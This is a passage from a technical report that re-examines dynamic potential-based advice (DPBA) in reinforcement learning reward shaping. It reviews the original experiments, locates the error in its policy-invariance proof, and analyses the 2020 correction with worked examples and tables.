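| Angle potential | 0.99 | 9860.0 | 8292.3 | 3744.6 | 2117.5 |
| DPBA | 0.4 | 9982.4 | 9180.5 | 8662.2 | 5228.0 |

DPBA has the highest average in every column. With tuned discount factors, its lead over the angle potential is small by the end, because both agents are close to the limit of 10,000 steps. The difference is larger over all episodes because DPBA came close to the limit sooner, after about 30 episodes. The differences between all the agents were significant in paired t-tests on the total steps per run.

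The paper also claims that DPBA had the lowest variance in both comparisons. Its standard errors support this only for the last ten episodes with tuned discount factors. At γ = 0.8, the agent that used the advice as its potential varied least, because it failed almost identically every time. The paper's table also gives the agent without advice two different standard errors for what should be the same results at γ = 0.8, although the averages match.

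Adding the advice directly worked quite well here, unlike in the grid. Harutyunyan and colleagues explain that getting stuck in a rewarding cycle can be good in cart-pole, where the agent is supposed to keep going for as long as possible. Repeatedly pushing towards the lean is a reasonable way to keep a pole up. They point out that the directly added advice still changes which policies are optimal, because an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would be ideal in the original problem but would earn no advisor reward. This change doesn't affect the score, because an agent that lets the pole sway and catches it for 10,000 steps does just as well.

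### Different discount factors, different problems

The tuned comparison is hard to interpret because the agents used different discount factors, and the discount factor is part of what defines the problem. If the pole falls ten steps from now, the penalty counts for 90% of its full size at γ = 0.99 and 11% at γ = 0.8, but only about 0.01% at γ = 0.4. With γ = 0.4, the DPBA agent gave almost no weight to any fall more than a few steps away. It had to get most of its guidance from the advice, and the advice was good. The result shows that DPBA delivers good advice effectively, which was the practical aim, but not that the agent solved the same long-term problem faster than the others. Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge the difference in their notation, which gives each agent its own Markov decision process with its own γ.

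Running all five agents at γ = 0.8 removes this difference but introduces another bias, because 0.8 was the best setting for the agent without advice, while the three agents other than DPBA that had help did best at 0.99. The paper gives no result for DPBA at 0.99, so we can't compare it with those three at their best setting. But 0.8 wasn't DPBA's best setting either, and its 8662.2 steps there were still well ahead of the next best result, 6357.1. This comparison is stronger evidence of faster learning than the tuned result.

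The 80.1 steps for the advice used as a potential may partly reflect how the agent chose its actions. Such a potential lowers the learned value of every advised push by 0.1. At γ = 0.8, the penalty for a fall 20 steps away counts for only about 1% of its full size, so an agent that picks the action with the highest learned value may push the wrong way until the pole is nearly down. Wiewiora and colleagues designed the biased greedy choice, which adds the potential back, to prevent this. Harutyunyan and colleagues call the agent that got 80.1 steps the closest to look-ahead advice but don't say whether it made the biased greedy choice. If it didn't, the comparison was unfair to the older method.

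### What helpful advice could not test

In both tasks, the advisor knew roughly what to do. The grid-world tested one real danger, the rewarding cycle, and the DPBA agent avoided it during the experiment. But the guarantee covered any reward an advisor might write, including one that leads away from the goal. When advice is good, an agent that wrongly defers to it looks the same as one that weighs it correctly. To tell them apart, the experimenters needed to try advice that conflicted with the task, but they didn't. Behboudian and colleagues say this is why the guarantee's failure went unnoticed.

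The measurements would also have made a small failure hard to see. Steps to the goal and steps balanced show how quickly an agent improves and roughly how good it becomes, but not whether its final policy is optimal in the original problem. The agents also took a random action 10% of the time throughout, so even an agent that had learned the shortest route through the grid, which is 38 steps, would usually have taken longer.

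The experiments did not test the convergence argument either. That argument requires the learning rate α for Q to become negligible compared with the rate β for Φ. Harutyunyan and colleagues kept β constant, at 0.1 in the grid and 0.2 in cart-pole. They started α at 0.05 and repeatedly multiplied it by 0.999, but didn't make clear how often.

If α decayed once per episode, it fell only from 0.05 to about 0.045 over 100 episodes. In the grid, α would then have started at half of β and ended at 45% of it. Φ learned faster than Q, but Q was still changing considerably while Φ settled.

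The formula for α uses t, which stands for a time step elsewhere in the paper. If α shrank at every step, it fell to a thousandth of its starting value after about 7,000 steps, less than one episode of the maximum length. The ratio would then approach zero as required, but Q would almost stop changing. In the grid, α might have lost most of its value after the agent without advice had reached the goal only a few times. Some of DPBA's advantage would then come from having useful rewards while α was still large.

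### Repeating the experiments with good advice

Behboudian and colleagues repeated both tasks before looking for a failure. In the grid task, they used the same rules, advice and learning parameters as the 2015 paper, with a reward of 1 at the goal, and averaged the results over 50 runs. DPBA again learned faster than Sarsa without advice.

Their cart-pole task differed enough from the 2015 one that they warn against comparing the results directly. They used a standard version from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. An episode lasts at most 200 steps and ends early if the cart leaves the track, whereas the 2015 cart bounced back from the edge. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, instead of a penalty when it falls. The advice was the same as before, with an advisor reward of 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole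 leans.

They averaged 30 runs and compared DPBA only with Sarsa without advice. Both agents had a discount factor of 1, so the objection to the tuned comparison doesn't apply. From five candidate values, they chose the learning rates that gave each agent the best learning curve. The best α was 0.1 for Sarsa without advice and 0.02 for DPBA, with β at 0.1, so Φ's learning rate was five times Q's. DPBA again learned faster.

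This replication makes it more believable that DPBA speeds up learning when the advice is good, because it finds the effect under different cart-pole rules and without changing γ between agents. Like the original, though, it did not test advice that conflicted with the task. The agent earned 1 for each step the pole stayed up and at most 0.1 in advisor reward for the same step, and it could collect more of either only by keeping the pole up longer. Behboudian and colleagues then used a separate and much smaller grid to test advice that led away from the goal.

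### People advising a game character

The method naturally suits advice from someone watching the agent. In Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015), *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, volunteers watched an agent play a public version of Super Mario Bros. and pressed a key whenever they thought it had done something good. The agent earned points for actions such as collecting coins and killing enemies, and lost points for getting hurt or dying. The paper uses DPBA's updates directly, treating each key press as a positive advisor reward.

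The game ran at full speed, with 25 decisions per second, and the advisors helped only for the first five episodes. The agent then played another 95 alone. On average, advisors pressed the key 45 times, or on about 1.5% of the steps. People react late, so a press might arrive after the action that earned it. Harutyunyan and colleagues relied on eligibility traces, which spread each error back over recent steps, rather than correcting for the delay. They treated any remaining mistiming as noise.

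Each of three groups had 21 runs. During the five advised episodes, agents with expert advisors scored 402 points and those with non-expert advisors 401, against −376 without advice. Over the whole run, the expert group scored 774, the non-expert group 677 and the group without advice 470. The expert group's lead of 304 points over the group without advice is about three times its standard error. The non-expert group's lead of 207 is less certain, at about twice its standard error.

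The paper reports no significant difference between expert and non-expert advice and suggests that the method is therefore robust to advice quality. But the non-experts were still trying to help, even though they didn't know how the agent represented the game and sometimes didn't know the game itself. The short advice phase also made lasting harm less likely. Once the key presses stopped, R† was zero on every step, so Φ would have moved back towards zero for the states and actions that the agent kept visiting. The shaping reward would have faded too, leaving the agent to learn mostly from the game.

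### Transferring a policy from an easier task

Brys and colleagues came closer to testing poor advice. Their advisor was a policy that an agent had learned in an easier version of the task, and they sometimes stopped that agent's training early. They compared DPBA with probabilistic policy reuse, a method by Fernández and Veloso in which a new agent follows the old policy with a probability that shrinks over time. They averaged each result over 100 trials.

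In the first task, an underpowered car has to rock between slopes to build up the speed to climb out of a valley. The old policy was learned in a version with one horizontal direction, and the new task had two. After only 25 episodes of training, the old policy was far from optimal. Shaping with it still led to faster learning than no transfer, but policy reuse did worse than no transfer. When the old policy was trained for 100 episodes and was nearly optimal, policy reuse started much better but then got worse before improving again. Shaping started slowly because the agent first had to learn Φ, but it again beat learning without transfer.

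The second task was to balance a pole ten times as heavy as the one in the easier task. When the old policy had been trained for 25 episodes, shaping benefited from it more than policy reuse did. After 100 episodes of training, the old policy was much better, and policy reuse outperformed shaping, which took about 600 episodes to catch up.

These results show that advice doesn't have to be optimal to help. But a half-trained driver or pole balancer still does many useful things, so the results provide little evidence about advice that consistently opposes the task. Brys and colleagues nevertheless counted DPBA's supposed guarantee as an advantage over policy reuse, which has to rely less and less on the old policy to keep its own convergence guarantee. They believed that shaping didn't need to phase out the advice in this way.

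The result of their third task, a Mario level, fits poorly with this belief. The old policy came from the same level without enemies. With an old policy trained for 100 episodes, the shaped agent still had a better policy than the agent without transfer after 1,000 episodes in the new level. If shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged and both agents learn it, they should end up performing equally well. Brys and colleagues explain that the usual theory didn't apply because the agent's state left out much of what was on the screen. That explanation is reasonable, and the agent without transfer may also simply have needed more time. But a shaping reward that permanently changed what the agent learned, in this case for the better, could have produced the same result.

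## Why does the proof of policy invariance fail?

The guarantee depends on a short calculation, equations 16 and 17 of the 2015 paper. It takes the telescoping sum used to prove policy invariance for ordinary state potentials and extends it to potentials that depend on the action and change during learning. The algebra is correct, but t stands for both the time since the agent visited a state and the time since it started learning, and Harutyunyan and colleagues mistakenly set both to zero at once.

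### The 2015 derivation, line by line

The aim is to find out how the shaping reward changes the value of taking action a in state s. The first line is the definition of an action value in the shaped problem M', the expected discounted sum of the task reward r and the shaping reward f:

Q*_M'(s,a) = E[Σ_{t≥0} γ^t (r_{t+1} + f_{t+1})], where s_0 = s

The condition in the paper names only the starting state, though the starting action has to be a as well. This slip does no damage. The second line replaces f with DPBA's shaping reward:

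= E[Σ_{t≥0} γ^t (r_{t+1} + γΦ_{t+1}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) − Φ_t(s_t,a_t))]

The third line splits this into three sums. The potential on arrival already carries an extra γ, so its sum can start at t = 1:

= E[Σ_{t≥0} γ^t r_{t+1}] + E[Σ_{t≥1} γ^t Φ_t(s_t,a_t)] − E[Σ_{t≥0} γ^t Φ_t(s_t,a_t)]

The last two sums contain the same terms with opposite signs, except that only the last one has a term for t = 0. That term is all that remains of the shaping reward:

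= E[Σ_{t≥0} γ^t r_{t+1}] − Φ_0(s,a)

The remaining sum of task rewards is the value in the original problem M. Equation 17 is the biased greedy choice, where the term to add back is Φ_0, which is zero in DPBA.

In the definition of an action value, t counts steps from the moment the agent takes a in s. That moment is t = 0 whether it comes on the first step of training or the millionth. In Φ_t, t counts the agent's updates to its table since training began, and Φ_0 is the table before any update. The second line of the derivation puts Φ_t inside the sum, which treats the two counts as the same. It therefore assumes that whenever the agent visits a state, it has not yet learned anything about the advice.

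This is true only on the first step of training. If the agent visits s on step 5,000, the potential is then Φ_5000(s,a), which may be far from zero.

A few lines earlier, when Harutyunyan and colleagues introduce the general form of their shaping reward, they correctly define t as the time at which the agent visits s and takes a. If they had kept that definition, the leftover term would have been the potential at the time of the visit.

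### The derivation with two counters

Behboudian and colleagues repeat the calculation with a separate letter for each count. Now t is the step of training on which the agent takes a in s, and k is the number of steps since then. The shaping reward k steps after the visit is

F_{t+k+1} = γΦ_{t+k+1}(s_{t+k+1},a_{t+k+1}) − Φ_{t+k}(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})

They discount these rewards and add them up from k = 0 to some large number W. The terms in the middle cancel as before, which leaves one potential at each end:

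γ^{W+1}Φ_{t+W+1}(s_{t+W+1},a_{t+W+1}) − Φ_t(s,a)

As W grows, the first term shrinks to nothing if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a table they are, provided the advisor reward is bounded too. Each update moves an entry of Φ part of the way towards −R†(s,a) + γΦ(s',a'). If the advisor reward is never larger than 1 in size and γ is 0.9, an entry that starts at zero can never get further from zero than 10. In a task with episodes, the programmer removes the first term by setting the potential to zero at the end. Either way, the result is

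Q^π_M'(s,a) = Q^π_M(s,a) − Φ_t(s,a)

This holds for every policy π, and the correct rule for choosing actions follows from it:

π(s) = argmax_a [Q(s,a) + Φ_t(s,a)]

The two results differ only in a subscript, but the subscript can change the agent's choice. Suppose going left is worth 5 in the original problem and going right 6, and after 5,000 steps the potential is −3 for left and −1 for right. The shaped values are then 8 and 7. Adding Φ_0, which is zero, doesn't change them, so an agent that follows the 2015 rule goes left. If Φ_5000 is added instead, the values are 5 and 6, and the agent goes right.

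Φ is the negative of the future advisor reward, so subtracting it raises the value of actions that lead to more advisor reward. The error therefore makes the agent favor the advisor's preferred actions, even when the task gives it a reason not to.

The cancellation itself is sound, even though Φ changes at every step. When the agent reaches a new state-action pair, DPBA looks up the pair's potential in the newly updated table and adds it to the reward. On the next step, it subtracts that pair's potential using the same version of the table, so what the agent learns in between changes later rewards but does not affect this cancellation.

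### How the error came to light

The correction first appears in Behboudian's master's thesis at the University of Alberta (graduation date spring 2020). According to its abstract, the thesis presents a new method, policy invariant explicit shaping, and "further" exposes a technical flaw in DPBA. In November 2020, Behboudian, Satsangi, Taylor, Harutyunyan and Bowling released a preprint with the same title, but its abstract instead gives exposing the flaw as the main contribution. A journal article with the same derivation came out in 2021.

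Harutyunyan, the first author of the 2015 paper, also co-wrote the correction, so Behboudian and colleagues are unlikely to have misread the original claim. They state that the 2015 relation is valid only for the first state-action pair the agent visits, and that starting Φ at zero is therefore not enough to guarantee policy invariance.

Later researchers have accepted the correction. Forbes and colleagues compare eight shaping methods, including their own, and mark only DPBA as failing to preserve the optimal policy. They give the look-ahead advice of Wiewiora and colleagues an intermediate mark, because it preserves the optimal policy only if the agent adds the potential back.

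*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sorts shaping methods into five classes by the strongest guarantee that still holds. The highest class contains methods that preserve the optimum exactly. DPBA was originally claimed to do this, but Bahrpeyma puts it in the lowest class, which contains methods supported mainly by experiments.

### Why each extension is safe by itself

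DPBA combines two earlier extensions of potential-based shaping, both of which work. Forbes and colleagues give a general condition that helps explain this. At every step, whatever remains of the shaping reward after the cancellation must not depend on the agent's current action. If the remainder does depend on that action, the agent can still meet the condition indirectly by adding the remainder back.

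A potential that depends only on the state meets the condition directly, even if it changes over time, because its remainder is the same for every action in that state. A potential over state-action pairs meets it indirectly if it is fixed, because the designer then knows the number that the agent has to add back.

| Potential | Remainder in the value of a in s at step t | What the agent has to add back |
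|---|---|---|
| Over states, fixed | −Φ(s) | Nothing |
| Over states, changing | −Φ_t(s) | Nothing |
| Over state-action pairs, fixed | −Φ(s,a) | Φ(s,a) |
| Over state-action pairs, changing | −Φ_t(s,a) | Φ_t(s,a), the current value |

Writing Φ_0 in place of Φ_t is harmless in the first three cases. With a potential over states, the wrong subscript changes every action's value by the same amount. With a fixed potential, Φ_0 and Φ_t are the same function. Harutyunyan and colleagues modelled their general form on these older results, where nobody would have noticed the error. It matters only in the last row, which covers DPBA.

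The table also shows why starting from zero seemed convenient. If a fixed potential over pairs is zero, the agent has nothing to add back, but the shaping reward is also always zero, so the agent gets no advice. DPBA can start from zero and still give advice only because Φ moves away from zero, which creates the remainder that the agent has to add back.

### An agent that should finish but waits

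The following example is this report's own. An agent is in a state with two actions. "Finish" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. "Wait" gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent in the same state. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The advisor gives 1 for waiting and 0 for finishing, which is bad advice.

In the original problem, finishing is worth 1, and waiting once and then finishing is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent should finish straight away.

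Suppose the agent does this, apart from an occasional exploratory wait, so rare that we can leave it out of the sums, and Φ has converged for that policy. Finishing earns no advisor reward, so Φ(finish) = 0. Waiting once and then finishing earns 1, so Φ(wait) = −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. The shaped values follow from these. When the agent finishes, the shaping reward is 0 − 0 = 0, and the value is still 1. When it waits and then finishes, the shaping reward for waiting is 0.9 × 0 − (−1) = 1, and the value is

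0 + 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

Waiting now has a higher Q than finishing, so an agent that takes the action with the highest Q switches to waiting, and Φ adjusts to the new policy. An agent that waits forever receives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in discounted advisor reward, so Φ(wait) falls to −10. The shaping reward for each wait is then 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, and the shaped value of waiting rises to 10. The agent never finishes and receives no reward from the task.

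| | Finish | Wait, then finish | Wait for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the original problem | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Potential Φ of the first action, after convergence | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| Value in the shaped problem | 1 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Shaped value plus the initial potential (the 2015 rule) | 1 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Shaped value plus the current potential (the 2020 rule) | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Adding the current potential back restores the original values in both cases. An agent that makes the corrected choice finishes, even after a long wait.

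The agent starts learning the wrong preference before Φ has fully converged. Suppose that the learning rate β for Φ is 0.5 and the agent has already learned that finishing is worth 1. The first time it waits and then finishes, the shaping reward is 0, and Φ(wait) drops to −0.5. The second time, the shaping reward is 0.5, so the update target for the value of waiting is 0 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. The third time, the target is 1.65. Q moves only a fraction of the way towards the target on each visit, so the agent goes on finishing for a while, but from its second exploratory wait the updates are already teaching it to prefer waiting.

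### A payment that comes one step early

The need to add a potential back is odd, because an agent ordinarily uses its values without correcting them. The correction is needed here because of what the reward depends on. In an ordinary problem, the reward for taking a in s and arriving in s' doesn't depend on the next action, a'. That action can affect only later rewards, all of which are included in Q(s',a').

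DPBA's shaping reward for the same step is γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a), which also depends on the next action a'. Part of the effect of choosing a' therefore arrives one step early, in the reward for the previous action, and Sarsa credits it to Q(s,a). The values that the agent compares when choosing an action in s' don't include this part.

In the example, suppose Φ(wait) stays at −1 and Φ(finish) at 0, and the agent has just decided to wait. If it finishes on the next step, the shaping reward for the first wait is 1. If it waits again and then finishes, the shaping reward is only 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 for the first wait and 1 for the second. Waiting again therefore lowers the reward on the first step by 0.9 and adds 1 on the second, which is worth 0.9 after discounting, so the two changes cancel.

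An agent that planned both steps in advance would find no advantage in the second wait. But DPBA's agent compares its options by their Q values, and Q(wait) includes the gain of 1 but not the loss, which Sarsa has already attributed to the previous wait. So the agent waits again, and on the next step the comparison favors waiting for the same reason.

This also gives another way to derive the corrected rule. Looking ahead from s, the part of the shaped return that depends on the next action is

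γΦ(s',a') + γQ(s',a')

The best next action maximizes this quantity, so it is the action with the highest Q(s',a') + Φ(s',a'). Φ must be the current potential because that is the one used in the shaping reward. An agent that chooses actions by Q alone leaves out the potential.

Harutyunyan and colleagues say that an agent that has learned the best policy for R + F can recover the best policy for R. But an agent that acts greedily on Q isn't learning the best policy for R + F in the sense their derivation uses. When rewards depend on the next action, the best policy need not be greedy on its own values, as it always is in an ordinary problem. In the example, the best action after a wait is to finish, but the greedy choice is to wait again.

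### The paper's two main claims conflict

A reader could have found the error without checking the subscripts, because the promise of policy invariance conflicts with shaping in expectation. The corrected equation shows which of the two claims is right. Write Q^π_†(s,a) for the discounted advisor reward that the agent can expect if it takes a in s and then follows π. A converged Φ is the negative of this, so

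Q^π_M'(s,a) = Q^π_M(s,a) − Φ^π(s,a) = Q^π_M(s,a) + Q^π_†(s,a)

The right-hand side is the value of the policy in a problem whose reward is R + R†, so shaping in expectation and the correct telescoping sum agree. Together they imply that DPBA with a plain greedy choice eventually learns the same values as an agent that gets the advice added directly to its reward, and will make the same choices.

Suppose the advice for waiting in the example is c instead of 1. With DPBA and Φ converged for the policy that finishes, waiting is worth 0.9 + c, which exceeds 1 when c is above 0.1. The threshold is the same if the programmer adds the advice directly, because waiting once and then finishing is also worth 0.9 + c. Once the agent has switched to waiting forever, waiting is worth 10c by either method, and it again beats finishing when c is above 0.1. The threshold is low because finishing now is worth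 only 0.1 more than finishing one step later. An advisor whose rewards are just over a tenth of the task's reward can therefore stop the agent from ever completing its task.

The two methods still differ before Φ converges. Because the advice starts slowly, a DPBA agent can stay out of a trap for some time, as it did in the 20 by 20 grid, but this protection ends once the agent has learned Φ for the states and actions that matter.

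Harutyunyan and colleagues objected that when advice is added directly in cart-pole, the agent may lose some optimal policies. That objection therefore applies equally to a converged DPBA agent.

The guarantee also fails when Φ does not converge, although the 2015 paper claimed that it would hold. Forbes and colleagues point out that Φ can converge only if the advisor reward stays the same over time. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, for instance, shrinks as the agent explores. With such a reward, the shaping reward need not match the advice, but the values still contain −Φ_t(s,a), whatever Φ_t is, so the agent may be misled in a way that not even the advisor intended.

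### Is at least the first action safe?

Forbes and colleagues summarise the correction slightly differently from Behboudian and colleagues. They write that DPBA keeps the optimal policy for the first action in a trajectory, but that later actions may not be optimal. If "trajectory" means an episode, the finish-or-wait example contradicts this, because DPBA does not reset Φ between episodes. After some training, the agent begins a new episode with Φ(wait) near −1, compares 1 with 1.9, and chooses the wrong first action.

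If "trajectory" means the whole of training, the statement is correct but of little use, because it applies only to the first action the agent ever takes. At that point all the agent's estimates are still at their starting values, so it has no basis for a good choice.

The statement would apply to a different method, in which the programmer resets Φ to zero at the start of every episode. The discounted shaping rewards in each episode would then add up to zero, whatever the agent did first. But each reset would also erase everything the agent had learned about the advice.

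The idea is partly right, though. In the example with Φ held at −1 for waiting and 0 for finishing, the discounted shaping rewards of an episode that begins with a wait add up to 1, whether the agent waits once, twice or ten times before it finishes. Measured from the start of the episode, all the later choices cancel out, and only the first leaves a remainder. But the agent makes each choice using values measured from that choice onward, so the action it is considering is always the first. The general condition of Forbes and colleagues therefore has to hold at every step, and checking it only at t = 0 proves little.

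### When the potential depends on the learner

The sum telescopes no matter what causes the potential to change, but Bahrpeyma argues that the implications for optimal policies depend on the potential's inputs.

The simplest case is a potential that follows a timetable fixed before training. The shaping reward then depends on the state and the time, so adding the time to the state makes the shaped problem an ordinary Markov decision process again. Similarly, if the potential is based on a running record that is enough to predict its own next value, such as a count of visits to each state, one can add that record to the state.

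DPBA's potential, Φ_t, depends on every action the agent has taken so far and on the policy that chose them, which in turn depends on Q. To make the shaped problem an ordinary one, the state would have to include the full Q and Φ tables. A result about optimal policies in that larger problem would concern agents that can condition their actions on the state of their own learning. Bahrpeyma warns that such a result does not carry over to the original problem, where invariance "should not be claimed" for potentials of this kind.

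In the example, if the agent waits once and then finishes, the shaped value of waiting is 0.9 while Φ is still zero and 1.9 once Φ has converged for the policy that finishes. If the agent then waits forever, the value becomes 10. Sarsa keeps a single estimate for waiting in that state. No single number is correct throughout, because the value changes as the agent learns, and the estimate always lags behind it.

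The same caution applies to the 2020 derivation. Behboudian and colleagues write Q*_M'(s,a) on one side of their rule as if it were a fixed function, but the potential on the other side changes with t. The equation is correct for the true values at a given moment, but the agent has only the estimates in its table, Q. These contain potentials from the times when the agent made its updates, which may differ from the potential it adds back. The difference vanishes if Φ eventually settles and Q has time to adjust. The potential is then effectively fixed, and the older result of Wiewiora and colleagues guarantees that adding it back gives the right choice. So the corrected method's guarantee is best understood as applying to the end of training, and it relies on Φ converging, which the 2015 paper argued for only in outline.

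Many modern agents store their experience in a memory and learn from it repeatedly, so a programmer has to decide which potential to use for an old step. Suppose an agent arrived at a pair when its potential was −1 and left before the potential changed, but the potential has since fallen to −3. With no discounting, the advice originally added −1 to the reward on arrival and +1 on departure, which cancel. If the program recomputes the arrival term with the latest potential but keeps the stored departure term, the two add up to −3 + 1 = −2. Bahrpeyma notes that this mismatch invalidates the telescoping argument for that stretch of experience.

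Recomputing both shaping rewards with the latest potential avoids the mismatch. They become −3 and +3, and the agent learns from an ordinary fixed potential until Φ changes again. The rewards in memory then change too, so the agent is learning a slightly different problem. If the potential depends on the action, the agent also has to add the same potential back to its action values whenever it chooses an action.

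## Does the failure show up in practice, and can the method be repaired?

An error in a proof may not affect how a real agent behaves, because the agent's estimates keep changing and exploration may correct bad behavior. Behboudian and colleagues therefore tested DPBA with an advisor who opposed the task. They ran the same test on corrected DPBA, in which the agent chooses its actions by Q + Φ_t. The correction made the method safe, but good advice no longer sped up learning.

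### An advisor who leads the agent away from the goal

The test uses a two-by-two grid with a start and a goal. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and stays in place if it moves into a wall. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for any other step. An episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.3. The advisor gives a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal.

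All the agents learned with Sarsa and started with every value at zero. Their exploration rate ε fell from 0.1 to 0, so by the end they followed their learned policy without the random actions that made the 2015 results harder to interpret. Behboudian and colleagues averaged the results over 50 independent runs.

With the same bad advisor, the agent using corrected DPBA reached the optimal policy and the agent using uncorrected DPBA did not. The results are published as curves of episode length, without a table, so readers must estimate the size of the gap from the graph.

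We can work out why the uncorrected agent fails here. Once Φ has converged, its learned values are the same as if the programmer had added the advice directly to the reward. Suppose the agent is next to the goal. Entering the goal is worth 1. If it steps away and back again forever, it earns 1 from the advisor on every second step, which is worth

1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … = 1.10

The agent therefore does better by never finishing. The sum is larger than 1 for any discount factor above zero, so the failure does not depend on the unusually low value of 0.3.

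An agent can also end up with a poor policy because it stopped exploring too soon. To rule this out, Behboudian and colleagues repeated the test with initial exploration rates of 0.3 and 0.5, and uncorrected DPBA still did not find the optimal policy. (The figure caption in the journal version gives these rates for the corrected agent, but the text of all three versions gives them for the uncorrected one.) This makes sense because more exploration makes the agent's estimates of the shaped values more accurate, and those values favour the wrong actions.

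### Good advice that slows the agent down

Behboudian and colleagues then reversed the advice, so that the advisor gave a reward of 1 for every move towards the goal. They expected the corrected agent to learn faster than an agent without advice, but the advice slowed it down, although it did eventually find the optimal policy.

To explain this, they looked at how the potentials changed during training. The journal version gives Φ for three pairs of cell and move:

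| Episode | Cell 1, right | Cell 2, up | Cell 3, left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.29 |
| 20 | −0.37 | −0.45 | −0.84 |
| 30 | −0.56 | −0.65 | −0.97 |
| 40 | −0.79 | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| 50 | −0.92 | −1.14 | −1.01 |
| 60 | −0.97 | −1.22 | −1.01 |

Φ starts at zero and learns from the negative of the advice, so it falls as the agent follows good advice. When the corrected agent chooses an action, it adds the latest Φ to Q. But Q contains the shaping rewards from earlier steps, when Φ was closer to zero. Adding the now more negative Φ therefore lowers the advised action's value by more than the shaping has raised it, and the action looks worse than it is. The potentials change little from about episode 50, which is also when the corrected agent starts to find the optimal policy.

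The first row fits this explanation well. The learning rate β for Φ was 0.1 in this experiment, so taking an advised move once lowers its potential from 0 to −0.1. A value of −0.09 after ten episodes suggests that the agent had hardly ever moved right from cell 1.

### The corrected agent as an ordinary learner with a disturbance

The explanation can be made exact with a short derivation, which is this report's own. Write Q' for the table that the agent learns from the shaped reward, and Q̃ for the sum that the corrected agent uses to choose its actions:

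Q̃(s,a) = Q'(s,a) + Φ(s,a)

Suppose the agent takes a in s and the next pair, (s',a'), is a different one. In a table, updating Φ(s,a) leaves Φ(s',a') unchanged, so the shaping reward is γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a), with both potentials as they were before the update. Sarsa then changes Q' as follows:

Q'(s,a) ← Q'(s,a) + α[r + γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a) + γQ'(s',a') − Q'(s,a)]

Inside the brackets, each Q' comes with the Φ of the same pair and the same factor in front, so the brackets contain r + γQ̃(s',a') − Q̃(s,a). On the same step, Φ(s,a) changes by βδ^Φ, where δ^Φ is its own temporal-difference error. Adding the two changes gives the update for Q̃:

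Q̃(s,a) ← Q̃(s,a) + α[r + γQ̃(s',a') − Q̃(s,a)] + βδ^Φ

Without the last term, this is the ordinary Sarsa update for an agent that has never received advice. The corrected agent therefore learns as an unadvised agent would, except that after every step its value for the action it has just taken also shifts by βδ^Φ. This shift is the only way the advice can affect its choices.

If the next pair is the same as the current one, for example when the agent pushes against a wall twice, the extra term becomes (1 + αγ)βδ^Φ. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.3, this is 6% larger and has the same sign.

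With a fixed potential, the extra term disappears and Q̃ follows ordinary Sarsa from a starting value of Q_0 + Φ. This extends Wiewiora's result, that shaping is equivalent to a choice of starting values, to potentials that depend on the action. Devlin and Kudenko showed that no choice of starting values can reproduce the effect of a changing potential. In corrected DPBA, the part that starting values cannot reproduce is the sum of these small shifts.

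Each shift to a state-action pair equals the latest change in the pair's potential. Because the potential starts at zero, the shifts always add up to the current potential, Φ_t(s,a), leaving aside the wall case. With positive advice, this sum is negative for every advised action the agent has tried and zero for any it has never tried. The first time the agent follows the advice, the shift typically lowers the agent's estimate of the action's value by β times the advisor's reward.

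The effect is temporary because Sarsa removes a fraction α of the remaining error in Q̃ each time the agent repeats the action. Once Φ stops changing, no new shifts occur and Q̃ approaches the true values of the original problem. If the environment involves chance, the shifts continue for as long as β stays constant, though they average zero once Φ has settled, and they fade if β shrinks.

### How long the disturbance lasts

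The table shows how much this matters for the last two moves before the goal, both of them advised. In this example, the agent always makes the two moves one after the other, with the learning rates that Behboudian and colleagues chose for the corrected agent with good advice (α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, with γ = 0.3). The table follows the earlier move, which is worth 0.3 in the original problem. The last column is for an agent with the same α but no advice.

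| Times the agent has made the move | Φ | Q' (used by uncorrected DPBA) | Q' + Φ (used by corrected DPBA) | Q without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.17 | 0.01 |
| 5 | −0.43 | 0.20 | −0.24 | 0.08 |
| 10 | −0.73 | 0.57 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| 20 | −1.06 | 1.13 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The agent without advice gives the advised move a positive value from its second attempt, but the corrected agent gives it a negative value until its seventeenth. During that time, pushing against a wall brings no reward from the task or the advisor and keeps a value close to zero, so a greedy agent would choose the wall over the advised move. Most of the corrected agent's first sixteen attempts at the move therefore have to come from exploration, which is decreasing.

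The last move does not have this problem. The goal's reward of 1, learned at a rate of 0.2, outweighs the advisor's −1, learned at a rate of 0.1, so the move's value is positive after one attempt. The problem affects the moves leading up to it, because the goal's reward reaches them late and discounted, while the shift from the advice reaches them immediately.

The table also shows why uncorrected DPBA learns quickly. After five attempts, its value for the move is 0.20, two and a half times the value without advice. But the value keeps rising, to 1.13 after twenty attempts and eventually to 1.6, because it includes the advisor reward still to come. This excess makes the right actions look attractive early when the advisor is good, but it makes the wrong ones look attractive permanently when the advisor is bad. The correction removes the excess in both cases, so it removes the faster learning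 as well as the lasting errors.

A changing potential over states alone avoids this trade-off, because the agent has nothing to add back.

### Two consequences of the algebra

If good advice at first pushes the corrected agent away from the right moves, bad advice should at first help it by discouraging the wrong ones. In the bad-advisor test, the agent lowers its value for stepping away from the goal as soon as it has tried such a step. The test is therefore easier for corrected DPBA than it seems, at least early in training.

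The learning rates in the experiment are consistent with this. For every agent, Behboudian and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for each rate and kept the values that gave the best learning curve:

| Learning rate | Sarsa without advice | DPBA with either advisor | Corrected DPBA with the good advisor | Corrected DPBA with the bad advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
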